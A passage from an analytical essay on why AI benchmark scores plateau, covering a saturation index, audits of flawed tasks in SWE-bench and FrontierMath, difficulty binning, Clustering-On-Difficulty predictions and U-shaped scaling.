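4. Compute the index, e^(−R²), which is 0.92.

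The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and it falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and those of 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9.

Older benchmarks tend to have higher index values. The index is 0.7 or above for 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those older than 60 months. That trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but in a regression on many properties at once, age and the number of items had the most consistent associations with the index. Benchmarks with more items had lower values.

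Keeping the test questions private had no reliable association with the index. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as rejecting the idea that private tests last longer. That seems too strong to me, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a large effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, had higher values than the other 20. They were also about 20 months older on average, so the comparison doesn't show whether the problems caused the clustering. People may have had more time to find problems in the older benchmarks.

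### How much depends on the index

The first step of the calculation treats 500 problems as if they were 22. Akhtar and colleagues do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full number of items would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and an index near zero. They do this for convenience, since the ordinary standard error for a random sample uses every item.

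R² is proportional to the effective number of items, so switching that number from √n to n raises the index to the power √n. The table shows the effect of this switch on five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through. LiveBench is a regularly updated mixture of tasks, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Spread of the top five, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
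|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order stays the same, but three benchmarks count as highly saturated with √n, while only LiveBench does with n, and just barely. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions of the index on all 60 benchmarks, the rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. So the ranking is fairly robust, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the choice of √n.

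The full n isn't clearly right either, because leaderboards often mix results from different prompts and scoring set-ups, and adding items doesn't remove that noise. An index based on repeated runs under identical conditions would be better, but few leaderboards publish them.

The link between the number of items and the index also comes partly from how the index is calculated. If a benchmark had four times as many items and the top models kept the same scores, R² would double and an index of 0.9 would fall to 0.81. This isn't a mistake, because larger tests do measure differences more precisely, but it means the association is weak evidence about whether models take longer to master larger tests.

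The labels also don't match a criterion used elsewhere in the paper. Akhtar and colleagues count two scores as statistically similar if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. With √n, all five benchmarks in the table meet that condition, including Humanity's Last Exam, which is labelled "low saturation" even though its scores differ by only 1.23 standard errors.

My main objection to the index from Akhtar and colleagues is that it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest reachable score. The top models are therefore near the ceiling by definition, and the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table even though its top scores are about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as a case of stagnation.

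The index can be high even when models fail nearly everything. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3%). Whatever the other four scored, the index is at least 0.78, which counts as "high saturation". The top models therefore score close together on the 29 benchmarks, but working out how many they have mastered requires an estimate of each benchmark's ceiling.

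### How a stagnated benchmark recovers

A stagnated benchmark still has sound questions that no top model solves. Once some models start to solve them, the scores spread out again. A saturated benchmark has hardly any such questions left, so only new or repaired questions can spread the scores out.

The gap benchmark from the previous section shows how much the index can change. If it has 200 items, five models with abilities spread from 2 to 4 all score between 49% and 51%, and the index is 0.99. Five later models with abilities from 4 to 6 score between 51% and 75%, and the index drops to 0.15. The items are the same for both groups, and the range of abilities is equally wide.

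In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design. They have in mind changes such as reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and models with access to tools. A forecaster who took the earlier clustering of scores as the limit of the test would have been wrong.

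Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the items that the best models still fail. Two organisations have done this for well-known benchmarks.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. A program then runs hidden tests on the fix. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

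For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details of the solution that the task doesn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. Another 26 tasks have tests for features that the description leaves out, and the remaining seven have other faults.

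If models got no credit on the 82 flawed tasks and all the others were sound, f would be 16.4% and the ceiling 83.6%. The best model would then have been less than three points below the ceiling. Its total errors fell by 24% over the six months, but its avoidable errors, measured from the ceiling instead of from 100%, would have fallen by 69%. On these assumptions, most of the apparent slowdown came from the flawed tasks.

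But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If those are all among the 82 flawed tasks, g was at least 0.38 and the ceiling at least 89.8%. GPT-5.2 could probably solve them because the tasks and their original fixes are public and ended up in training data. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks.

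Scores have since risen far above 83.6%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, so g is at least 0.82. Part of the rise may come from the test set-up, which differs from the one used for the February scores. Newer models may also have memorised more of the fixes or become better at guessing what hidden tests will check, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks. We can't tell from the aggregate score which of these explanations are correct.

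Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low. This may conflict less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because OpenAI's reviewers examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely. The 59.4% of those tasks that they found faulty make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. As models improve, however, faulty tasks cause a growing share of the remaining failures, so an error rate that matters little at a score of 40% can account for most of the failures at 80%.

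Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good fix either. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three of the projects review fixes written by AI models, and the maintainers would have rejected many that passed (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

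With f = 30% and g = 0, the ceiling would be 70%, ten points below a score that a model had already reached. So g must be at least 0.34. Models pass some broken tasks because the tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes, which was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks. But even if models passed all of those, the other broken tasks would keep the ceiling at 75.3%. Models must therefore also pass some tasks whose tests are supposedly too strict or whose instructions are incomplete or misleading. Since some broken tasks are solvable, the ceiling can't be calculated from their share alone.

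### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the whole collection. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If models could not earn credit for any of those 19 problems before the update, the highest possible score on Tier 4 was 62%.

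Epoch AI had already found such a case in January. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a problem with a faulty grading program. After the fix, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 got credit for answers they had given earlier. On a test of 48 problems, each one is worth about two percentage points.

The table lists Tier 4 scores on both sets. The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other three come second-hand from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post about Epoch's update.

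| Model | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Old | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Old | about 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |

The table's two GPT-5.5 rows show that the same model gained about 37 points when the problems changed. The 50-point jump from the best old score to the best new one is therefore not due to better models alone.

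The corrections alone can explain nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 had been losing a point because of almost every faulty problem. On the old set, 35% is about 17 of 48 problems. If the model had failed all seven problems that Epoch later removed, dropping them would raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41%. If it had also failed all 12 faulty problems and then solved every one after the correction, it would reach 29 of 41, or 71%.

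Chance may have contributed a little. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the old set, but eight different problems across both runs. On a test this small, a difference of a few points between runs means very little.

Leaked answers are a less likely explanation here than on SWE-bench. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The difference isn't statistically significant, and leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

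The old and new scores therefore can't be compared directly, because the two sets have different problems and different ceilings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, much of which probably happened earlier, while faulty problems were hiding it. Scores on the 31 Tier 4 problems that Epoch neither corrected nor removed would measure the pace of improvement more fairly, if the test conditions were also the same.

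## How should questions be sorted by difficulty?

Checking a stalled score for a composition effect takes four steps:

1. Choose a source of difficulty labels, such as how often people fail each question.
2. Fix the boundaries of the difficulty bins (groups of items of similar difficulty) before looking at the scores to be compared.
3. Plot each bin's average score on the same horizontal axis as the aggregate score.
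4. Split each change in the aggregate score into the contributions of the bins.

The split is simple arithmetic. If bin k holds a share wₖ of the items and a model's average score in it is Aₖ, then the aggregate score is the sum of wₖ · Aₖ over all K bins. From one model to the next, it changes by

ΔS = w₁ · ΔA₁ + w₂ · ΔA₂ + … + w_K · ΔA_K

where ΔAₖ is the gain within bin k. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy, 10 medium and 30 hard items, and that three successive models score 61.6%, 68.2% and 83.4% on it.

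| Bin | Share | Bin gain, model 1 to 2 | Contribution | Bin gain, model 2 to 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 10% | 30 | 3.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 42 | 12.6 |
| All | 100% | | 6.6 | | 15.2 |

Model 2 improved a lot on medium items, but there are so few of them that this added only 3 points to the aggregate score. Most of model 3's jump comes from the hard items. The formula requires both models to answer the same items, so it doesn't work across a revision like FrontierMath's.

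Some benchmarks publish scores by difficulty tier. *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests how well models understand large engineering drawings, reports medium and hard questions separately. GPT-5.5 scores 34.3% on medium and 29.4% on hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 56.6% on medium and 48.5% on hard. The mix of medium and hard questions hardly affects the size of this jump, because the gains are about 22 and 19 points and any weighted average of the two tiers would have risen by about 20.

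Difficulty mattered much more on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a collection of competitive programming problems. In 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems in one attempt without external tools, and none of the hard ones.

### How wide the bins should be

Narrow bins show more detail but contain fewer questions. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) divides problems by their official ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Ratings from 800 to 1400 count as easy, 1401 to 1900 as medium and 1901 to 3500 as hard. These boundaries follow the site's user ranks, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the models' results.

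The study uses 15 problems for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty tiers, 315 in all. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 15 problems has a standard error of about 13 points. Pooling the seven algorithm types gives 105 problems per tier and cuts the standard error to about 5 points. That is enough to detect a large difference between easy and hard problems, but 15 problems from a single combination are too few for most comparisons.

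Another option is to rank the items by difficulty and cut the list into bins of equal size. All bins are then equally precise, but gaps in difficulty disappear from the chart. Splitting the gap benchmark into ten equal bins would put five at each extreme. The bin numbers would not show the empty stretch between bins 5 and 6, whereas fixed boundaries would show it as empty middle bins.

### Four sources of labels

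| Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Human solving time | Tasks that take people longer are also harder for models |
| Human success rate | Models struggle with the questions that people often fail, and the people who tried different questions were equally able |
| Expert tiers | Experts can judge what models will find hard |
| Model success rate | The models used for sorting struggle with the same questions as the models being compared |

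Sorting tasks by how long people take to solve them measures difficulty in a natural unit, time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results and then ties the difficulty scale to human solving time, so models' results on a task can be used to predict how long it would take a person. But some tasks take people a long time because they are tedious, and these may be easy for a model.

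Human success rates need a correction for who took the test. If 30% of entrants solve a problem at an elite tournament and 30% solve another at a school contest, the tournament problem is probably much harder.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, standardised difficulty labels across six datasets. Three of the datasets have labels based on human results, from mathematics contests, programming problems and chess puzzles. For mathematics, they fitted item curves to the share of students who solved each problem, which the contest organisers publish. For programming and chess, they used Glicko-2, a rating system for players, and treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. A problem's rating rises when somebody fails it, and rises more if that person has a high rating.

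The other three datasets are GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (school science) and Winogrande (common-sense questions about pronouns). Their difficulty ratings come from thousands of language models' answers. Every dataset's ratings run from 0 to 1, which makes charts easy to read, but a chess puzzle and a mathematics problem that are both rated 0.5 aren't necessarily equally hard.

Ding and colleagues split each dataset into thirds by difficulty and tested six leading models of the time. Performance fell clearly from the easy third to the hard one. There were exceptions at a finer level. For example, Claude 3 Opus did better on some harder chess puzzles than on easier ones.

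### Do models struggle with the same questions as people?

Evidence is mixed on whether human measures of difficulty match what models find hard. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset. They compared these estimates with measures based on human judgement, such as school grade, number of reasoning steps, answer length and expert ratings. Most of the rank correlations were close to 0, which means no relation, while 1 would mean the same order. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, but the correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

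*RIDE* (2025) finds a rank correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and difficulties estimated from 35 models' answers. On MATH-500, however, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the median model-based difficulty mostly rises through the five human-assigned difficulty levels, with exceptions such as the lowest level in geometry. These findings are compatible because the medians can rise steadily even if problems within each level vary so much that the level is a poor guide to the difficulty of any single problem.

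Ding and colleagues asked 50 participants to judge which of two problems was harder, with five people judging each pair. The majority judgement matched the model-based order for 94% of pairs on GSM8K, 74% on ARC and 73% on Winogrande, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many participants said the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to rank, so unreliable human judgements may explain part of the disagreement.

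These comparisons mostly test how hard people think a question is, or crude stand-ins for difficulty such as length, so they are weaker evidence against labels based on how often people actually fail. The results by thirds on contests, programming and chess suggest that labels of this kind work reasonably well for models.

Expert tiers can even be in the wrong order. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), models of all strengths do worse on medium questions than on hard ones. The medium questions require calculations more often. Answer length is also a weaker clue in them, since the correct option is the longest in 40.5% of medium questions, compared with 55.6% of hard ones.

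Difficulty labels based on a single model transfer surprisingly well to other models. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, adjusted its puzzle generator until Gemini 3 Flash solved 65% to 85% of the easy puzzles, 40% to 60% of the medium ones and 15% to 35% of the hard ones. Accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task, excluding those where the model failed nearly everything.

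Inaccurate labels mix easy and hard items in the same bin. If 10% of the items in each half of the gap benchmark had the wrong label, a model with θ = 3 would score about 90% on the "easy" bin and 10% on the "hard" one, instead of nearly 100% and nearly 0%. When later models solved the hard items, scores on the "easy" bin would also rise, because it contains some of those items.

Sun and colleagues object to using failure rates as difficulty labels, since failure by a weak model is poor evidence that an item is hard. They instead estimate item difficulty and model ability together. But both methods rank the items in the same order, and so divide them into the same equal-sized bins, if every model attempts every item equally often, all item curves are equally steep, and no item can be answered correctly by guessing. The objection matters mostly when different models have attempted different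 items. In *RIDE*, where both measures come from the same models, failure rates and estimated difficulties correlate almost equally with human ratings.

### Sorting and plotting with the same results

The most serious mistake is to sort questions by the same results that the chart then shows. Questions end up in the "hard" bin partly because the models used for sorting had bad luck on them, so those models' scores on that bin are too low. Their scores on the "easy" bin are too high because good luck helped put questions there.

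An extreme case shows how large this error can be. Suppose eight models guess every answer on a long test of equally difficult four-option questions. Each question gets two correct answers on average, but by luck about 10% of the questions get none and another 11% get at least four. An evaluator who doesn't know that the models are guessing sorts the questions into thirds by how many models got them right, then tests a ninth model that also guesses.

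| Bin | The eight sorting models | New model |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy" third | 43% | 25% |
| "Medium" third | 24% | 25% |
| "Hard" third | 9% | 25% |
| All | 25% | 25% |

Nothing has changed, but if the evaluator plots the new model next to the old ones, it seems to have gained 16 points on hard questions and lost 18 on easy ones, while the aggregate score stayed the same. Wu and Lo propose that such opposite trends are real and cancel out in the average, so their evidence needs to be checked for this error.

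Using more models to sort the questions reduces the problem. With 100 guessing models, scores would be about 30% on the third of questions ranked easiest and 20% on the third ranked hardest. With 4,000, the gap would be only about 1.5 points. These estimates assume that the models guess independently. Fine-tuned versions of one model often give the same wrong answers, so thousands of leaderboard entries may help no more than a much smaller number of independent models would.

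In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France and its regions, no locally run model scores above 41% on the hard tier. The paper notes that low scores are expected there because model failures define the tier. Human reviewers rechecked 149 suspiciously hard questions and found them valid, which makes faulty questions a less likely explanation for the low scores but doesn't remove the selection effect.

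Hard subsets of larger benchmarks carry the same risk. The hard subset of *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, contains the 400 questions per task that were hardest for 14 models. Those models would be at a disadvantage if compared with newer ones on this subset.

The remedy is to sort the questions using one set of models and plot the scores of another. Kordi and colleagues tested their ten bins on Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the sorting. Accuracy still fell from each bin to the next, so the bins reflect real differences in difficulty. Another option is to sort by some of a model's repeated attempts and plot the others. This removes the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't help if, for example, the model has learned a wrong fact that other models haven't.

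A simple way to check difficulty labels is to test a model that guesses, which should score about the same in every bin. In one subject area of *BhashaBench V1* (2025), a benchmark of Indian professional and cultural knowledge, a model with 270 million parameters scores 28.1% on easy questions and 26.8% on hard ones, while GPT-4o scores 66.4% and 47.1%. If the small model had also scored 20 points lower on the hard questions, the labels would be suspect.

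With reliable bins, evaluators can also measure how far an improvement spreads to easier or harder questions. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest on neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, and models sometimes did worse on distant bins than before the training. Improvement can therefore be limited to a narrow range of difficulty, and a benchmark with a gap in that range can more easily miss it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions is a special case, though, and larger models trained on more data probably improve more broadly.

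### Grouping questions by how they improve

Items can also be grouped by how success on them changes as models grow. This is the idea behind Clustering-On-Difficulty, a method from ByteDance that predicts a large model's benchmark scores from those of smaller models. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, describe it as follows:

1. Train eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters, using the same architecture and mix of training data.
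2. Have each model answer every item 100 times. An item's success rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, form its difficulty vector. To reduce noise, repeat this at the checkpoints just before and after the chosen one and average the results.
3. Set aside items that none of the small models ever solves, and cluster the rest so that items with similar vectors are together.
4. Fit a curve of accuracy against training compute to each cluster.
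5. Extend the curves that look reliable to the large model's compute, and average the predictions, weighted by cluster size.
6. Convert this prediction for part of the benchmark into one for the whole benchmark.

A question's vector of success rates across models contains more information than its average. Two questions could both average 30%, but one could stay at 30% for every model while the other rises from 0% to 90% as models get larger. Only the second suggests that a still larger model will do better.

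Xu and colleagues clustered the items with a modified version of MeanShift, an algorithm that finds dense regions in the data. After each round, items too far from their cluster's centre go back into the pool, along with all items in clusters of fewer than ten. The algorithm then runs again on the pool, and the process repeats until nothing changes. This keeps each cluster compact but leaves many items without one, including 34% of those in BIG-Bench Hard.

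The curve for a cluster is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) · e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and a and b determine how accuracy rises with compute. The parameter c sets the ceiling, which is g + (1 − g) · e^(−c). The fitted curves and the small models' results separate three kinds of cluster:

- On extrapolatable clusters, accuracy rises with model size toward a sufficiently high ceiling. Xu and colleagues require a > 1, b > 0.1 and 0 ≤ c < 1.
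- On non-extrapolatable clusters, accuracy hardly grows or the fitted ceiling is too low, so extending the curve would be unreliable.
- On non-emergent clusters, the small models have not yet begun to improve.

The direct prediction uses only extrapolatable clusters, which cover 94% of MMLU-Pro and 77% of MATH, but just 53% of BIG-Bench Hard. Finally, the researchers fit a smooth, rising curve that converts the score on these clusters into the score on the full benchmark. The curve must map 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%. Its other points come from the small models and from Qwen2-72B, an openly available model that anchors the curve near the top.

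### How accurate the predictions were

Xu and colleagues predicted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. By the figures in their paper, that model used about 27 times as much training compute as the largest of the eight small models. The table lists errors in percentage points.

| Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering-On-Difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |
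| The same without the Qwen2-72B anchor | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Curve fitted to success rates over 100 attempts | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Power law in several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Prediction through training loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The full method has half the mean error of the best baseline. Much of this advantage depends on the anchor. Without it, the method's error is only 0.45 points lower than the baseline's. The two baselines that also received the anchor had mean errors of 3.08 and 3.60.

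The anchor, Qwen2-72B, happens to be about as capable as the target. If Xu and colleagues had used its scores as their predictions, without any modelling, the mean error would have been 2.62 points, lower than every baseline's and about the same as that of Clustering-On-Difficulty without the anchor. Nobody could have been sure in advance that the two models would match, and the full method still does better. But the baselines in the table look easier to beat, because the anchor's scores alone beat them.

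The choice of clustering algorithm matters just as much. The mean error is 2.51 points with ordinary MeanShift and 3.06 with k-means, a standard method that needs the number of clusters in advance. The k-means error is practically the same as the best baseline's. Xu and colleagues compared these algorithms on the same model and benchmarks they used for the final result. Because the comparison covers only one target model, the 1.55 may be partly luck, and errors on a new model could well be larger.

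Two further tests support this suspicion. When the 70-billion-parameter model was trained further on high-quality data, the mean error of new predictions was 2.18 points. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (32 billion here), the mean error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for the baseline, a single exponential curve. The largest error was 8.11 points, slightly above the baseline's 7.86. The clusters in this test came from models that use all their parameters for each token, so they transfer to a different architecture, but with a clear loss of accuracy.

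The paper is unclear about whether the target's results were used in the clustering. The main text says they were not, which is essential for avoiding the sorting error. But an appendix gives the difficulty vectors nine entries, which matches the eight small models plus the target. This may be a slip, as the main text is explicit, but if the target supplied the ninth entry, the reported errors would be too low.

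### The mathematics behind the clusters

Xu and colleagues justify the clustering with a theorem about averages. Let L be a model's loss on an item, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Its success rate is then e^(−L). Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of L over the items in a cluster. Writing e^(−L) as e^(−μ) · e^(−(L − μ)) and expanding the second factor to second order gives

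average success rate ≈ e^(−μ) · (1 + σ²/2)

The linear term drops out because L − μ averages zero. Items with unequal losses therefore have a higher average success rate than e^(−μ), the rate at their mean loss. If σ² is small, e^(−μ) alone is accurate enough, and the known power law for loss then gives the curve y(C).

The theorem in the paper corrects the success rate differently, to e^(−μ) + σ²/(2μ), which is wrong. It relies on a correct lemma, which says that the ordinary average of a set of numbers exceeds their geometric mean by about their variance divided by twice their average. The lemma should be applied to the success rates, but the theorem uses the mean and variance of the losses. With μ = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the uncorrected success rate is 13.5%, and the paper's term adds 12.5 percentage points instead of 3.4. The paper's term is always at least 2.7 times the correct one.

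The error doesn't affect the predictions, because the fitted curve leaves the correction out. Clustering is also still justified, since grouping similar items shrinks either version of the term. But the error changes the condition for a good cluster. Xu and colleagues require σ²/μ² to be small, whereas σ² itself has to be small. A cluster with a mean loss of 10 and a variance of 4 meets their condition, with σ²/μ² = 0.04, even though the expansion is far too inaccurate there.

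### What the small models cannot reveal

According to the appendix on limitations, the method has many settings to choose, needs many items, and works poorly when the target model is itself fairly small, because the models used to predict it then fail too many questions. Xu and colleagues also exclude multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. The theorem assumes that models answer directly, so it doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning first, as most leading models now do. The method still gave reasonable predictions on tasks with written reasoning, but those predictions have no theoretical basis.

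A wide gap in the difficulty profile is a more basic obstacle. Suppose the small models on the gap benchmark have abilities up to θ = 2. They solve almost all the easy items and almost none of the hard ones, so only the easy items can enter the direct prediction. A target with θ = 4 and one with θ = 6 would both score nearly 100% on the easy items, yet their scores on the full benchmark are 51% and 75%. A conversion curve gives only one full-benchmark score for each easy-item score, so it can't separate the two targets. Clustering can therefore predict a jump only if the small models or an anchor model have already started to solve some of the items that cause it.

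### Mixtures of topics

Averages can mislead in the same way when a benchmark mixes topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which is supposed to be high if a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark. They group questions for which a model's predicted answers are similar, and give each group i a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · e^(−((Aᵢ − S)/h)²)

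where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, Aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, S the aggregate score and h a scale that depends on how much the accuracies vary. Harmony is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum. It is 1 if all the weights are equal and near 0 if one group has nearly all the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found large differences in Harmony across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. Biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, for example, so a model that is good at biology can score well despite weaknesses in physics or geography. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed about the same on those with high Harmony. However, they removed up to half the questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% from the high-Harmony ones, so accuracy was likely to change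 more on the low-Harmony benchmarks anyway.

Their results for two OLMo 2 models are more relevant to stalled scores. As training continued, Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while average accuracy barely increased. This suggests that the models were getting better at some topics and worse at others.

Such results are hard to interpret because Harmony is always 1 when a benchmark has two topics of equal size. Both accuracies are then equally far from the average, so both weights are 0.5, however much the topics differ. A model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, the paper's own example of an uninformative average, would get a perfect Harmony value. A table of accuracies by topic would show the 40-point difference.

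## Can opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out?

A score can also stall because models get better at some questions while getting worse at others. Suppose a model scores 40% on the easy half of a benchmark and 20% on the hard half, and its larger successor scores 50% and 10%. Both score 30% overall. If the next model improves on both halves, the score will jump. On the gap benchmark, by contrast, the score stalls without models getting worse at any question.

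In October 2024, Wu and Lo proposed this as an explanation for emergent abilities, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published their paper in 2025. Their evidence comes from models of that period, which are far weaker than today's.

### The pattern in 56 models

Wu and Lo tested 56 language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and on five tasks from BIG-Bench. As training compute grows, accuracy on all six stays flat and then rises sharply.

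Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first, so it can miss gradual changes. They therefore used a continuous score, a variant of the Brier score that forecasters use to grade probabilities. If p is the probability a model gives to the correct option, as a share of the total for all the options, its score on the question is

score = −(1 − p)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A model that gives all four options the same probability scores −0.5625. If it raises p from 25% to 40%, its score improves to −0.36, even if it still gives a wrong option a higher probability.

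The analysis has four steps:

1. Plot performance against the logarithm of training compute and pick, by eye, the threshold where the jump begins. The chosen values are 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, depending on the task.
2. Average each question's score over the models below the threshold.
3. Rank the questions by this average and cut the list into groups. MMLU gets ten, with about 1,400 questions each.
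4. Plot each group's average score against compute, for models on both sides of the threshold.

As compute grows, scores on the hard groups fall and then rise, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. Scores on the easy groups follow an inverted U, rising and then falling, before they improve steadily. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancel, so the overall score stays flat. It rises sharply once the easy groups start to improve again, because scores on the hard groups are no longer falling fast enough to offset the gains.

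### Tempting wrong tasks

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on a hard question, even though it has usually learned more. Wu and Lo explain this with a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to the wrong answer. One of their examples is a physics question whose answer depends on the words "doesn't flow". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will pick an option that fits "flows". A smaller model that has learned no physics will guess, so it is more likely to be right. An even larger model takes the negation into account and answers correctly.

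The idea comes from research on inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, in which 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organisers also tested the entries on models that contestants couldn't use, so the declines are unlikely to be quirks of the models contestants used to choose their questions.

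One winner, NeQA, adds negations to ordinary two-option questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?" with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models score at chance, about 50%. In many model families, scores drop below chance beyond about 10²² training FLOPs, because the larger models link beagles with dogs but don't account for the "not".

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested this explanation by measuring the two skills separately on their own, larger version of NeQA. They found that accuracy on the original questions, without negation, rises roughly in a straight line with model size. The ability to tell a negated question from the original stays low and then rises steeply. If q is the accuracy on the original questions and u the chance that a model notices the negation, then

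accuracy on negated questions = u · q + (1 − u) · (1 − q)

The second term is there because a model that misses the negation is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. With invented values, the formula gives a U:

| Model | Original questions (q) | Notices negation (u) | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
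| 4 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Both skills improve or stay the same at every step, yet the score on negated questions falls by 20 points before it recovers.

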